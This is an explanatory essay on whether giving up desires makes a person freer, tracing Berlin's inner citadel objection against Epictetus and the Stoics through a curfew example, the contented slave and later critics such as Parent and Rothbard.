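# Does wanting less make a person freer? The inner citadel objection

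## What does it mean to become freer by wanting less?

The inner citadel objection is an argument in political philosophy against the idea that people can make themselves freer by giving up desires. The name comes from Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), which describes a person who, hemmed in by forces too strong for him, stops caring about everything that others can take away or block. Berlin compared this to a retreat into an inner citadel, which he thought might bring serenity but not more liberty. He gave the text as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, and it has since been the most discussed and most contested of his writings, according to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page on the history of its drafts. The idea he was attacking is far older, and its best-known ancient defender is the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who had once been a slave.

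Suppose that being free means that nothing stops a person from doing what she wants. Someone who wants to do something and runs into an obstacle is then, to that extent, unfree. She can end this unfreedom by removing the obstacle, perhaps by persuading or defeating whoever put it there, or by ceasing to want the thing. Either way, nothing now stops her from doing what she wants, so on this definition she is free. Rousseau, whom Berlin quotes, wrote that the truly free man "desires what he can perform, and does what he desires". Giving up the want is often easier than removing the obstacle, and for a person facing a tyrant it may be the only option within her power.

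### Two senses of liberty

Whether wanting less can make a person freer depends partly on what "free" means, and Berlin's lecture is the usual place to start. Like most political philosophers, he used "liberty" and "freedom" interchangeably. He separated the question of how large an area a person has in which to act without interference from others from the question of who, or what, controls what the person does. Negative liberty concerns the first question and is the absence of obstacles that other people put in the way of what one could do. Positive liberty concerns the second and is control over one's own life and will.

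The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) shows how far the two kinds of liberty can differ, using the example of a driver who turns left at a fork and then right at a crossroads. Nobody forced her to turn or closed the other roads, so she has complete negative liberty. But she is driving to buy cigarettes before the shop shuts because of a craving she would rather not have, and the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. She lacks positive liberty because she is not in control of herself.

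If the smoker's craving vanished, she would be back in control. This is one reason believers in positive liberty more readily accept that losing a desire can free someone. But her case differs somewhat from the one at issue here. Nobody is keeping cigarettes from her, and she would be glad to lose the craving because she disowns it, not because she cannot satisfy it.

On Berlin's account, only other people can take away a person's negative liberty. It would be odd to call a man unfree because he cannot jump ten feet in the air. Similarly, a person is unfree to leave her house if a neighbour locks her in, but merely unable to leave if a snowdrift blocks the door. Philosophers disagree about the cases in between, especially poverty. Berlin thought that whether a poor man's lack of money counts as unfreedom depends on one's theory of what made him poor. Many later theorists of negative liberty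 hold that lacking money does make a person unfree, since a shopkeeper will stop anyone who tries to leave with a jacket he has not paid for.

Who makes the rules is also a separate question from how much they restrict people. Berlin pointed out that an easygoing despot might leave his subjects a wide area of negative liberty, while a democracy might leave its citizens a narrow one. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, he said that in the positive sense of liberty, by contrast, the amount of control is comparatively unimportant if the source of authority lies in me, or in us.

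### Options, frustrated desires and renunciation

An option is something a person could do or choose, whether or not she wants it. An option is open if nobody blocks it and closed if somebody does. Because an option doesn't have to be wanted, a person's options can stay the same while her tastes change.

A frustrated desire, or unmet want, is an unfulfilled desire that a person still has. If she loses the desire, it is neither fulfilled nor frustrated.

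Renunciation is ceasing to want something because it cannot be had, while the obstacle stays in place. It is easy to confuse with self-control, but a dieter who walks past the bakery has only resisted his desire for cake. He still has the desire, and it remains frustrated. Berlin himself distinguished the ascetic, who eliminates his desires, from the follower of Kant, who identifies freedom with resisting and controlling them. Renunciation also differs from losing interest in something one could have had. And when a ruler or an advertiser works on people until they no longer want what they used to want, they have lost the desire without renouncing it, although counting their desires afterwards would not reveal the difference.

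### A curfew in three states

In a hypothetical town under curfew, a resident has ten ways to spend an evening. The curfew forbids three of them: choir practice, the late film, and visits to friends across town. From time to time she wants to do each of these three, and also to read or cook at home. The other five are permitted but don't interest her. The police enforce the curfew so well that nobody gets round it, and nothing else ever stops her from doing what she wants.

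At the start, seven of her ten options are open, and she has three frustrated desires. The frustration can end in two ways. One is renunciation, in which she reconciles herself to the curfew and after a while no longer wants to sing, see films or visit anyone. The other is for the council to repeal the curfew, which leaves her wants as they were.

| | At the start | After renunciation | After repeal |
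|---|---|---|---|
| Things she wants to do | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Frustrated wants | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of wants met | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| Options open | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Whether she renounces or the council repeals, the number of her frustrated wants falls from three to zero and the share of her wants that she fulfils rises from 40% to 100%, so neither figure is enough to tell which happened. The number of open options is enough, because it stays at seven when she renounces and rises to ten when the council repeals.

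The reason does not depend on the particular figures. Let $W$ be the set of things she wants and $O$ the set of options open to her. The number of her frustrated wants is $|W \setminus O|$, and the share of her wants that she fulfils is $|W \cap O| / |W|$. (If she wanted nothing, she would have no frustrated wants, and the share would be undefined.) The number is zero, and the share is 100%, exactly when everything in $W$ is also in $O$. The council meets this condition by making $O$ bigger, and she meets it by making $W$ smaller. The number of open options is $|O|$, which does not depend on $W$, so she cannot change it by changing what she wants.

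While some wants are still frustrated, the share of wants fulfilled is slightly more informative than the number frustrated. She fulfils 2 of 4 wants if she gives up only choir practice, and 3 of 5 if the council permits only choir practice, but two wants are frustrated in both cases. Once no wants are frustrated, the shares are equal too.

The order of events matters too. Suppose she renounces first and the council repeals the curfew a year later. Her frustrated wants stay at zero and her share stays at 2 of 2. By either measure the council has done nothing for her, although she can now go out in the evening.

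A third way of counting wants, by the number fulfilled, does distinguish the outcomes in this case, with two fulfilled after renunciation and five after repeal. But this number too can rise while the curfew stands. If the resident, having given up on the choir and the rest, came to want the five permitted pastimes that used to bore her, she would fulfil seven wants out of seven, which is more than repeal would have given her.

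Counting open options also has drawbacks. It gives the ten activities equal weight, which nobody planning an evening would do. The count would still have been seven if the curfew had forbidden three activities that bore her, though most people would regard that as a much lighter burden. It is hard to explain why it is lighter without mentioning what she wants.

Gerald MacCallum's analysis of freedom helps locate the disagreement. MacCallum, an American legal philosopher, argued in 1967 that all claims about freedom have one form: a certain agent is free from certain constraints to do or become certain things. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who seem to be using different concepts of freedom are filling in those three places differently. In the curfew case, repeal changes the constraints. Renunciation changes neither the resident nor the constraints,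 so it can make her freer only if the third place lists just the things she wants to do, and therefore shrinks as she wants less. If the list includes all ten activities whether or not she wants them, renunciation doesn't change how free she is.

### The contented slave

A curfew is a mild imposition, and a reader might be willing to let the resident call herself free once she has stopped minding it. Philosophers therefore usually test the idea on a harsher case, that of the contented slave: a person held in slavery who wants nothing that slavery forbids. The case puts pressure on three statements, each of which looks reasonable on its own:

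- A person is free if nobody prevents her from doing what she wants.
- Nobody prevents the contented slave from doing what she wants.
- A slave is not free.

The three claims cannot all be true. The second only describes the case, so either the definition of freedom or the conviction about slavery must be wrong.

Defenders of negative liberty give up the definition "unprevented from doing as one desires" and tend to say instead that a free person is unprevented from doing whatever she *might* desire. The slave who does not want to leave the estate is then unfree, because she might come to want to leave and her owner would stop her. In the curfew example, the revised definition covers all ten activities, since the resident might come to want any of them. The original covers five at the start and two after she gives up some of her desires.

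Some defenders of positive liberty accept that a person can become freer by desiring less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Scottish philosopher John Macmurray as an example. This view implies that the contented slave is free after all. Other defenders would first ask how she came to be contented, which the description of her case leaves open. She may have renounced her old desires, her owner may have conditioned them out of her, or she may never have had any that slavery forbids. On John Christman's account, positive liberty depends on how a person formed her desires rather than on their content, so whether the slave is free could depend on which of these happened.

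The contented slave differs from the slave of a kindly master, who also appears often in this literature. The kindly master leaves his slave alone, whatever she wants, and the puzzle is whether she can be free while he keeps the power to interfere. The contented slave's master may forbid nearly everything, and her case is a test because she never wants to do anything he forbids.

### Why the question matters

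The question matters for liberty because the answer affects how a government could claim to have made people freer. If losing a desire frees a person as much as removing an obstacle does, a council can make its residents freer by getting them used to a curfew, without repealing it. If it doesn't, someone has to explain what a person gains from having an option she doesn't want to take.

We can also ask whether wanting less makes a person better off. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled. Depending on how the theory counts fulfilment, the resident who renounces the desire may end up exactly as well off as the resident whose council repeals the curfew, or considerably worse off. Renunciation could also be bad for liberty and good for welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes freedom from happiness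 because a free person can be miserable and an unfree one happy.

The same problem arises when someone builds a machine to satisfy people and judges it by how few unmet wants they have left. It could succeed by getting people what they want or by making them want less. A designer who looked only at the number of unmet wants could not tell which had happened, just as someone who knows only that the resident's three frustrated desires have fallen to zero cannot tell whether the curfew is still in force. Berlin had a human version in mind when he grouped the "hidden persuader" who conditions his customers with the tyrant who conditions his subjects.

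## Why did the Stoics and others think that giving up desires makes a person free?

Epictetus taught Stoic philosophy in Greece around the year 100. He wrote none of it down, but his pupil Arrian recorded his talks as nearly word for word as he could. Four of the eight books of these *Discourses* survive, along with the *Enchiridion*, a short handbook of extracts. In the long chapter on freedom that opens Book 4 of the *Discourses*, Epictetus calls a person free if he lives as he wishes. Nobody compels or hinders him, he gets what he desires, and he never falls into what he is trying to avoid.

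This definition would not have surprised an educated Roman, since Cicero had already defined liberty as the power to live as you wish. But Epictetus applied it very strictly. He thought that free people must always get what they want, and not by luck. A man with no complaints today may still have a master who is away and will be back, like a slave at the Saturnalia, the festival when Roman masters let their slaves enjoy themselves.

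This makes the Stoic standard harder to meet than the one in the curfew example. There, a resident had no frustrated wants if everything she wanted was among her open options, or $W \subseteq O$. Epictetus requires $W \subseteq S$, where $S$ is the set of things that nobody could ever take from her. The resident who has given up choir practice, films and visits still wants to read and cook at home, and the council could forbid those too. So Epictetus would not call her free, even if the council repealed the curfew.

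### What nobody else can take

A standard this strict is useful only if $S$ contains something worth wanting. In *The Discourses of Epictetus, with the Encheridion and Fragments*, Epictetus looks for such a thing by asking which of our abilities can judge itself. You can use grammar to choose the words in a letter to a friend, but not to decide whether to write to him. Only reason can examine both itself and everything else, and it is the one thing the gods have put in our control. More exactly, we control "the right use of appearances", meaning how we judge the impressions that reach us and what we do about them. Epictetus has Zeus apologise that he could not also make the body and property safe from interference.

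*The Enchiridion* opens by distinguishing our opinions, impulses to act, desires and aversions, which are up to us, from our bodies, property, reputations and public offices, which are not.

In Book 4 Epictetus defends putting desires on the first list and one's own body on the second by questioning a pupil. The pupil agrees that nobody can make him assent to what seems to him false, but says that someone could force him to want to do something by threatening him with death or chains. Epictetus replies that the threat works only on someone who fears death or chains, and that despising them is the pupil's own act. The pupil then asks what happens if he tries to walk and somebody holds him back. Epictetus answers that this person has stopped the pupil's body, as he might stop a stone, and denies ever having said that walking was up to the pupil.

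That leaves the will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Epictetus, his favourite word for it is *prohairesis*, which Aristotle also uses in his ethics, where translators usually write "choice" or "decision".

The doubtful step is the claim that desire is up to us. Nobody can stop feeling hunger, grief or a fear of prison just by deciding to. Epictetus knew this, and prescribed training. The student should practise letting go of attachments from morning to evening, starting with an earthen pot or a cup, then moving on to a tunic, a little dog, a horse and a small estate, and eventually to his own body, his children and his wife. On this view, desire is up to us roughly as speaking Greek is up to someone willing to study it for years. Epictetus had not completed this training himself. When he imagines being asked whether he is free, he answers that he wishes and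 prays to be, but still values his poor body too much.

### How a desire creates a master

According to the *Enchiridion*, a person's master is whoever has the power to give or take away what that person wants or wants to avoid. One person can therefore be another's master only by controlling something the other cares about. Epictetus says that people fear the death, banishment, prison and loss of property that Caesar can inflict, not Caesar himself.

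Epictetus applies this idea to a senator who has twice been consul and is outraged to hear that he is a slave. Who could compel me, the senator asks, except Caesar, the lord of all? Epictetus answers that the senator has just admitted to having one master. He then asks whether the senator has ever been in love and, at a girl's command, done humiliating things that he would have considered tyranny if Caesar had ordered them.

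People with a master can escape by taking away the master's control or by ceasing to care about what the master controls. They usually can't take away the control, but Epictetus thinks they can always stop caring. He therefore concludes that we acquire freedom not by possessing everything we desire "but by removing the desire".

A slave can therefore be freer than his owner. If he wants and fears nothing that his owner controls, he has no master in Epictetus's sense, while his owner may have several. Epictetus's own owner, Epaphroditus, was a former slave who became Nero's secretary and helped Nero kill himself. A later emperor, Domitian, put him to death for it. Epictetus does not mention Epaphroditus in the chapter, but he describes the same type of man, a friend of Caesar who sleeps badly, cannot enjoy his dinner, and fears losing his head rather than being whipped. His example of a free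 man in captivity is Diogenes the Cynic, who scolded the pirates who had captured him for feeding their prisoners badly. When they sold him, he immediately began telling his buyer how to dress and how to bring up his children.

Epictetus did not admire contentment in itself, and he would not have called every contented slave free. He says that the more comfortably tame lions live, the more slavish they are. A tame lion's comfort depends on the keeper who feeds it, so the keeper remains its master even if the lion doesn't mind.

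The caged birds in the same passage fit his theory less easily. They pine, and some starve rather than submit, because they want to fly in the open air. Their captor controls whether they can, so by the rule in the *Enchiridion* they should be thoroughly enslaved. Yet Epictetus admires them for loving liberty, and says that the only free animals are those that die once caught. He could answer that flying is part of a bird's nature in a way that moving about is not part of a human being's. Later in the chapter he says that it is human nature to do good, co-operate with others and wish them well, and a prisoner can still do some of that. Without this claim about human nature, it is hard to see why a bird that taught itself not to want to fly would be any better than the lion.

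### Wanting whatever happens

The Stoics also had a way of avoiding frustration without wanting less. The *Enchiridion* advises the student to wish for things to happen as they do happen. In Book 4 of the *Discourses*, Epictetus applies this to himself, saying that if God wills that he should have a fever or go to the rack, then he wills it too. A person who manages this has at least one very large desire, and nothing that happens can frustrate it.

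Susanne Bobzien, a historian of ancient philosophy, observes that Seneca also equated freedom with submission to fate, in line with the Stoic doctrine of his time. Braicovich (2019), in *Freedom and determinism in Epictetus’ Discourses*, credits her with analyzing what "depends on us" in early Stoicism and how that idea was later connected to freedom.

Submission made sense to people who believed that a wise and good god ran the world. Epictetus compares a human being to a guest at a festival, who should leave gratefully when the host shows him out. Someone who does not believe in such a god has less reason to be grateful, and may feel that he is only agreeing in advance to whatever is done to him.

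### Marcus Aurelius and the citadel

Berlin's image for this way of life, the citadel, is also Stoic. In the *Meditations*, his private notebook, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote that the mind that is free from passions "is a citadel". He added that a person has no safer refuge, and that anyone who knows of it and does not go there is unhappy (text reproduced by Lexundria).

Marcus's citadel keeps attackers out, but Epictetus had used the same image for an acropolis inside us that tyrants occupy. The tyrants are our attachments to the body, possessions, honours, children and friends. Epictetus said we have to demolish this fortress, "not by the sword, not by fire, but by opinion". Both men thought that we become safe by changing our judgments.

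Marcus is writing about security here, and does not say that the citadel gives a person more liberty. The person inside it is still meant to have feelings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*, Stoic happiness includes imperturbability and freedom from passion, but also *eupatheiai*, or "good feelings".

### Is Stoicism sour grapes?

Berlin called the doctrine a sublime form of sour grapes. In the fable, a fox decides that some grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. If a bunch fell at his feet, he would presumably eat it and change his mind.

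The Stoic claims he would not change his mind. He thinks that just and honourable acts are good, that unjust and disgraceful ones are bad, and that everything else, including life, death, wealth and prison, is neither good nor bad. He takes the same view of wealth in his own house as of wealth he will never see. Epictetus compares life to a banquet at which a guest should take a polite portion of what reaches him and not grab at what has yet to come round. But he most admires the guests who decline even the dishes in front of them, which is not renunciation, since they could have had the food.

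A Stoic can still choose some things over others. When Epictetus imagines friends asking him to make money so that they can have some, he says he will if they can show him how to do it while staying modest, faithful and magnanimous. He also says he prefers life to death and pleasure to pain. The Stoics called such things "preferred indifferents", which it is reasonable to choose but a mistake to need. So they gave up their attachment to these things. Marcus had an empire and Seneca was very rich, so their low opinion of wealth is hard to explain as a response to failing to get it.

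Whether the Stoic differs from the fox depends on why he thinks that external things are not good, and Epictetus has more than one reason. One of them is close to the fox's. The *Enchiridion* tells the student to ask whether anything that troubles him is in our power and, if it is not, to say that it does not concern him. This moves from "I cannot be sure of keeping it" to "it does not matter". The fox dismissed only grapes he could not reach, but this reasoning applies even to things the student already has. The conclusion does not follow, however. Parents cannot guarantee that their child will live, but that is no evidence that the child's life is not a good thing.

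Epictetus's other main argument, which does not mention control, is that anything does badly when its condition is contrary to its nature. Whether a fighting cock has done well, for example, depends on whether it wins, not on whether it is hurt. Human nature is to do good and to co-operate, so the judges who condemned Socrates fared badly and Socrates did not. If this is right, wealth and safety are not goods even for people who have plenty of both.

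Unlike the fox who called the grapes sour without tasting them, Epictetus also draws on the experience of people who got what they wanted. A freed slave thinks he will be happy once he wears the gold ring of a Roman knight. After the ring he wants a military post, then another, and when he finally becomes a senator he enters what Epictetus calls the most splendid slavery.

These arguments seem to separate the Stoic from the fox, but to prove less than he needs. The argument from human nature may show that acting well is part of a good life, perhaps the most important part, but it does not show that acting well is the only part. Aristotle also reasoned from human nature, and he thought that happiness required some external goods. The unhappy senator is evidence that rank disappoints people, but not evidence about health or the company of one's children.

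Berlin suggested that the view caught on because people retreat into themselves when the outside world is especially cruel or unjust. He connected the Stoic ideal with the fall of the independent Greek democracies to Macedonia. The classicist A. A. Long gives a similar history in Literary Hub's *What the Stoic Philosophers Knew About Being Free* (2018), an excerpt from his book on Epictetus. Athens had lost its political autonomy by the time Stoicism began there, and its philosophers turned from legislation to personal well-being. This history is a reason to suspect that some early Stoics were consoling themselves, but it doesn't show that their theory was false.

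### Rousseau, Macmurray and the Buddhists

Rousseau's condition for freedom is easier to meet than Epictetus's. Rousseau's truly free man desires what he can perform and does what he desires, but he needs no guarantee that he will always be able to do what he wants. The curfew resident meets Rousseau's condition once she has lost interest in going out, although she fails Epictetus's.

Rousseau, however, wanted people's desires to match their powers, not to be as small as possible. The line comes from *Émile*, his 1762 book on education, where he also warns that if our desires were smaller than our powers, some of those powers would lie idle.

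The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Macmurray's *Conditions of Freedom* for the view that a person can become freer by desiring less. Someone can hold this view without any Stoic theory about which things are good, but then it makes no difference which desires a person loses or why. A prisoner who stopped wanting to see his family would gain as much freedom as one who stopped wanting fame.

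Buddhists aim to end craving rather than all desire, though both Berlin and the Stanford Encyclopedia group Buddhist sages with the Stoics as people who free themselves by extinguishing desires. Early Buddhist texts trace suffering to *taṇhā*, literally "thirst" and usually translated as "craving", and the path they teach is meant to end this craving. The texts use another word, *chanda*, for the wish or zeal to do something, and a monk making the right kind of effort has to arouse it. Buddhists also encourage the wish that others be free from suffering.

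Buddhists hold that craving brings suffering even to people who get what they want, because nothing they get will last. So their reason for giving it up doesn't depend on somebody having blocked what they crave, either. Most Buddhists also deny that there is a permanent self, which makes the inner citadel an odd image for their aim, since the image implies a self to protect.

### Is this the freedom that tyrants take away?

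Epictetus says that no tyrant can take away the freedom he describes. When an imaginary tyrant threatens to chain him, he replies that the tyrant can chain his leg, but that not even Zeus can overpower his will. He tells approvingly of Agrippinus, a Roman who heard that the Senate was trying him and went to exercise and take his cold bath. When Agrippinus learned that he had been banished but could keep his property, he proposed dinner at Aricia, a town on the road out of Rome. Agrippinus remained free in the Stoic sense, but Nero's government had made him less free in the ordinary sense, because he could no longer live in Rome.

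The Stoics may have meant something other than legal freedom. Literary Hub's excerpt from Long partly supports this reading. He writes that Stoics, from the beginning, treated freedom and slavery as ethical and psychological conditions rather than marks of social status. Zeno, who founded the school, held that only the wise are free and that nearly everyone else is a slave. Long grants that this can sound insensitive to people who were actually enslaved, but he also points out that it was radical, in an economy built on slavery, to say that a person's freedom did not depend on legal status.

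William Stephens, in *Stoic Lessons in Liberation*, connects Epictetus's idea of freedom with integrity and with the self-respect that brings happiness. Many of Epictetus's heroes fit this idea well. Socrates refused to arrest an innocent man for the Thirty Tyrants, and the senator Helvidius Priscus told the emperor Vespasian that he would go on attending the Senate and saying what he thought right, even if it killed him. Carter and Huseynli (2026) similarly observe in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty* that Berlin associated Epictetus more with the independence of the wise person than with extinguishing desires.

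Epictetus started from the common definition of freedom rather than presenting his own as a separate good with the same name. He told a consul that he was a slave, and told slaves that legal freedom would not give them what they were looking for. Long thinks that for Epictetus, Berlin's two kinds of liberty are so close that each entails the other. On this view, whoever wants to be free from coercion should want only what he completely controls. This works if coercion means getting in the way of what a person wants, but not if a person can be unfree to do something he has no wish to do. Agrippinus, for example, was unfree to stay in Rome whether or not he minded leaving.

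Epictetus's story of the freed slave illustrates the difference. While still a slave, the man looks forward to going wherever he chooses. After his release he has nowhere to eat, flatters a rich man for his supper, falls unhappily in love and misses the days when someone else bought his shoes. He is miserable even though, as far as Epictetus tells us, nobody now stops him from going where he chooses.

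## What is Berlin's argument against the retreat to the inner citadel?

In section III of his lecture, Berlin argues that anyone who expects to become free by giving up desires, as Epictetus did, has mistaken something else for liberty. He first makes the retreat sound reasonable, writing in the first person as a man who is making it. This man compares himself to a ruler whose frontiers are too long to defend and who shortens them. He used to want happiness, power or knowledge, but he cannot command them, so he decides to "strive for nothing that I cannot be sure to obtain". Eventually he cares about nothing outside his own reason or soul, and a tyrant can no longer control him by threatening his property or family.

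Berlin sees some of the same attitude in countries that cut themselves off from foreign politics or trade. He calls this a search for security, which people have also called a search for freedom. The rest of the section gives several reasons to think the two are different.

### The amputated leg

The man in retreat says he could stop the pain of a wounded leg by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg. If he cuts it off and trains himself to want nothing that requires it, he will not miss it.

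Both treatments end the pain, but only one leaves him able to walk. Asking only about the pain would not reveal this difference, just as counting frustrated wants did not reveal the difference in the curfew example.

Berlin's analogy assumes that an attachment is more like a leg than a wound. Epictetus would say that the fear of exile is the wound, and a person who loses it has lost nothing worth keeping. To answer him, Berlin would need a view about which attachments are worth having, and the analogy doesn't supply one.

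The comparison with amputation also makes renunciation look more damaging to liberty than it is. The amputee can do less than he could before. The curfew resident still has seven open options after she stops wanting to sing, the same number as before, although she may lose the ability to sing if she never practises. But Berlin only has to show that renunciation doesn't increase her liberty, and the unchanged number of options is enough to show that.

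### The tyrant and the hidden persuader

Berlin's main argument is a *reductio ad absurdum* against defining liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, which he says is in effect John Stuart Mill's definition. Under this definition, a man who can do little of what he wishes could become free by wishing for less. A tyrant could also liberate his subjects by conditioning them to lose their original wishes and embrace the way of life he has invented for them, because they could then do everything they wish. Berlin says that the tyrant may have made them feel free, but that what he has created is "the very antithesis of political freedom".

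Berlin adds that a "hidden persuader" might do the same to his customers. The phrase was topical because the American journalist Vance Packard had published *The Hidden Persuaders*, a bestseller about advertising, in 1957.

Berlin's argument persuades only readers who agree that the conditioned subjects are unfree. Most will agree, but they may do so for either of two reasons, both found in Berlin's section III. One is that the tyrant's prohibitions may still be in force, so he would stop anyone whose old wishes came back. The other is that the conditioning itself may make the subjects unfree. Berlin takes this second reason from Kant, who held that manipulating people treats them as objects without wills of their own, even if it makes them happier.

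The Kantian reason doesn't apply to Epictetus, who trained himself and could explain why. A defender of the old definition could repair it by adding that a person's wishes must be her own, much as Christman does for positive liberty. The tyrant's subjects would then be unfree, but Epictetus would still have made himself freer by wanting less. To reject that conclusion too, Berlin has to rely on the prohibitions. Suppose the curfew resident talks herself out of wanting to see her friends, with no encouragement from the council. The police will still turn her back if she changes her mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit later formalized this version of the argument.

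### Behind locked doors

Berlin next imagines escaping an adversary by going indoors and locking every entrance and exit. He says he may be freer there than if the adversary had captured him, but he asks whether he is freer than if he had defeated or captured the adversary. He evidently expects the answer to be no.

Epictetus might object that he could never have defeated his owner, let alone Nero. If he could only retreat or be captured, even Berlin seems to recommend retreat. But Berlin is comparing amounts of liberty, not giving advice, and a prisoner with no hope of release would still be freer outside.

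The comparison in one way makes the man who retreats seem freer than he is. Someone who locks himself in his house is freer than a captive in a cell because he can still walk from room to room. Renunciation doesn't give a captive this freedom, since he remains confined to the same cell whether or not he still wants to leave it.

Berlin adds that people can also overcome obstacles by removing them, such as by persuading somebody to make room in a carriage or conquering a threatening country. He admits that such acts may be unjust and may even enslave others, but says they plainly increase the freedom of the person who does them. So a person can be right to retreat even when fighting would make him freer, and Berlin doesn't claim otherwise.

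### Complete safety

If freedom means safety from frustration, then any desire that could be frustrated makes a person less free. Berlin says that the logical end of shedding such desires is suicide, because nobody who exists in the natural world can be wholly secure. In the notation of the curfew example, the number of frustrated wants is $|W \setminus O|$. If others could close every option, leaving $O$ empty, she can be certain that this number will stay at zero only if $W$ is empty too. The dead meet this condition, but it would be very odd to call them the freest people.

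This argument assumes that every desire is vulnerable, which Epictetus denied. He thought that nobody could frustrate the desire to judge and choose well, so he could stop giving up desires long before he had none left. This exception is doubtful, since a blow to the head or a drug can damage a person's judgment. Among the ancient Stoics, Chrysippus thought that a wise man could lose his virtue through drunkenness or melancholy, while Cleanthes thought that he could not lose it.

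Berlin credits Schopenhauer with seeing that only death brings total liberation of this kind. But Schopenhauer thought suicide a mistake, because people who kill themselves still want life and object only to the conditions of their lives. His ideal was a living person whose will had gone quiet. Unlike the dead, such a person might have many options, but under the definition of freedom Berlin is attacking, those options would not make him any freer.

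### The definition Berlin had to correct

In section III, Berlin refuted a definition he had used near the start of the same lecture, where he wrote in 1958 that political liberty is "the area within which a man can do what he wants". Mises Daily's *Isaiah Berlin on Negative Freedom*, a chapter from the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard's *The Ethics of Liberty*, quotes this sentence alongside its replacement. By the 1958 definition, the tyrant who conditions his subjects does enlarge their liberty.

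The philosopher Richard Wollheim pointed out the inconsistency in February 1959, in an anonymous review for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Ricciardi, in *Berlin on Liberty*, names Wollheim and MacCallum as early critics whom Berlin felt obliged to answer, although he replied to very little of the enormous later literature. Ricciardi also notes that Berlin was writing a lecture for a lay audience and did not aim at fine analysis, which may be why he used an everyday phrase without noticing what it implied. He was still using the phrase in a television interview in January 1962, when he explained that the positive sense of freedom was not so much a matter of "allowing people to do what they want". This suggests that he still thought of the negative sense in those terms.

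Berlin corrected his definition of political liberty when he republished the lecture in *Four Essays on Liberty* in 1969. It became "the area within which a man can act unobstructed by others". In a new introduction, he conceded that if freedom were a matter of satisfying desires, a person could increase it as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them.

The correction did not remove every trace of the old idea. In the 1969 text Berlin still says that the criterion of oppression is the part other people play "in frustrating my wishes". This doesn't contradict the new definition, because it concerns which restrictions are oppressive rather than how much liberty a person has. But a reader who took it as a guide to what liberty is could easily return to the 1958 definition.

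Most readers now never see the original sentence, because editors usually reprint the corrected text, sometimes under the earlier date. One teaching extract introduces Berlin's essay as a lecture given in Oxford in 1958 and then prints the 1969 wording. Another reprint uses the corrected wording, but its credit dates *Four Essays on Liberty* to 1959, ten years too early. A reader who has only these versions could reasonably wonder why Wollheim complained.

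### Open doors and potential choices

According to the passages in Mises Daily, the introduction defines freedom as "the absence of obstacles to possible choices and activities", where the obstacles come from "alterable human practices". Berlin explained this with an image of doors. A person's freedom depends on how many doors are open, how far open they are and how much they matter in his life, but not on whether he wishes to go through them. Obstacles to his potential choices therefore count as well as obstacles to his actual ones.

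An example in Mill's *On Liberty* shows the difference this makes. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that someone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and he does not desire to fall into the river. On the corrected definition, the rescuer does infringe his liberty for a moment, but has a very good excuse. The rescue is justified either way. But Berlin insists on the difference between coercing a man for his own good and claiming that he has not been coerced because it is for his own good. An official who can make the second claim no longer has to justify the restraint.

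The open-doors definition has its own limit. Suppose the tyrant finishes conditioning his subjects and then repeals all his prohibitions, confident that nobody will take advantage of the change. Every door is now open, and nobody would stop a subject who chose to go through one. The subjects therefore seem to have complete negative liberty, even though the tyrant has arranged for them never to use it. Berlin could still condemn what the tyrant did to them, but only on the Kantian ground that manipulating people is wrong, or by saying that they lack positive liberty.

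### What Berlin concedes

Berlin grants in the lecture that ascetic self-denial can be a source of integrity, serenity and spiritual strength. He goes further in the 1969 introduction, where he says that teaching a man to want only what he can get may make him happier or more secure, and that a person who rises above the obstacles in his way attains "freedom in one sense". His example is the Stoic Posidonius, who, in agony from an illness, told the pain to do its worst, since it could never make him hate it.

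After this last concession, the dispute might seem to be only about words, since the Stoics could call Posidonius free in one sense and the liberals could call a healthy man with many open doors free in another. Berlin replied that his sense is the more basic one, because it is the sense in which people lose their freedom when somebody imprisons or enslaves them. He also feared that conflating the two senses would help oppressors justify themselves, because a government that had closed many doors could then claim that its citizens can be free without them.

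Berlin had already made a similar point about other values in section I of the lecture. He writes that he might willingly give up some of his freedom to reduce inequality or misery, and might be right to. But "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed", and he thinks it is a confusion to say that the loss has produced some other kind of freedom. If the curfew resident becomes calmer after renouncing her evenings out, she has gained calm rather than freedom, though the calm may be worth more to her than the evenings were.

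### Does the new definition confuse freedom with opportunity?

The American philosopher W. A. Parent argued in a 1974 survey article that the correction had led Berlin into a different mistake, confusing freedom with opportunity. Mises Daily reports this objection, and Rothbard endorses it. Berlin did write that "the freedom of which I speak is opportunity for action". Parent says that someone who is too busy to buy a concert ticket has no opportunity to buy one but is still free to do so. He also says that an employer who refuses to hire a man because he dislikes redheads reduces the man's opportunities without invading his freedom.

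The concert example doesn't count against Berlin. He counts only obstacles that come from what other people do, so he too would say the woman is free to buy a ticket even if she is busy with her own projects. Berlin was using "opportunity" more narrowly than we do in everyday speech, where it also covers time, luck and the weather.

The redhead is a harder case. The employer has closed a door, and his refusal is an alterable human practice. If only one employer refuses him, Parent's description seems natural. If every employer in the country does, the man cannot get a job because of what other people have decided, and many would say he has lost some freedom. Even then, refusing to deal with a person seems different from stopping him. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal leaves her suitor with one fewer option, but few people would say she has made him unfree. So Parent has found a real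 gap, because Berlin needs an account of which closed doors count as restrictions on liberty, and the image of doors doesn't provide one.

Rothbard would count only physical interference with a person or his property as a restriction of liberty. He adds, crediting David Gordon, that a law against rejecting redheads would itself be an obstacle to the employer, so removing obstacles can increase some people's liberty only by reducing that of others. Berlin would agree that liberties conflict, and he quotes the saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows. But this doesn't mean that total liberty can never rise, since being able to earn a living presumably matters more than being able to reject applicants for their hair.

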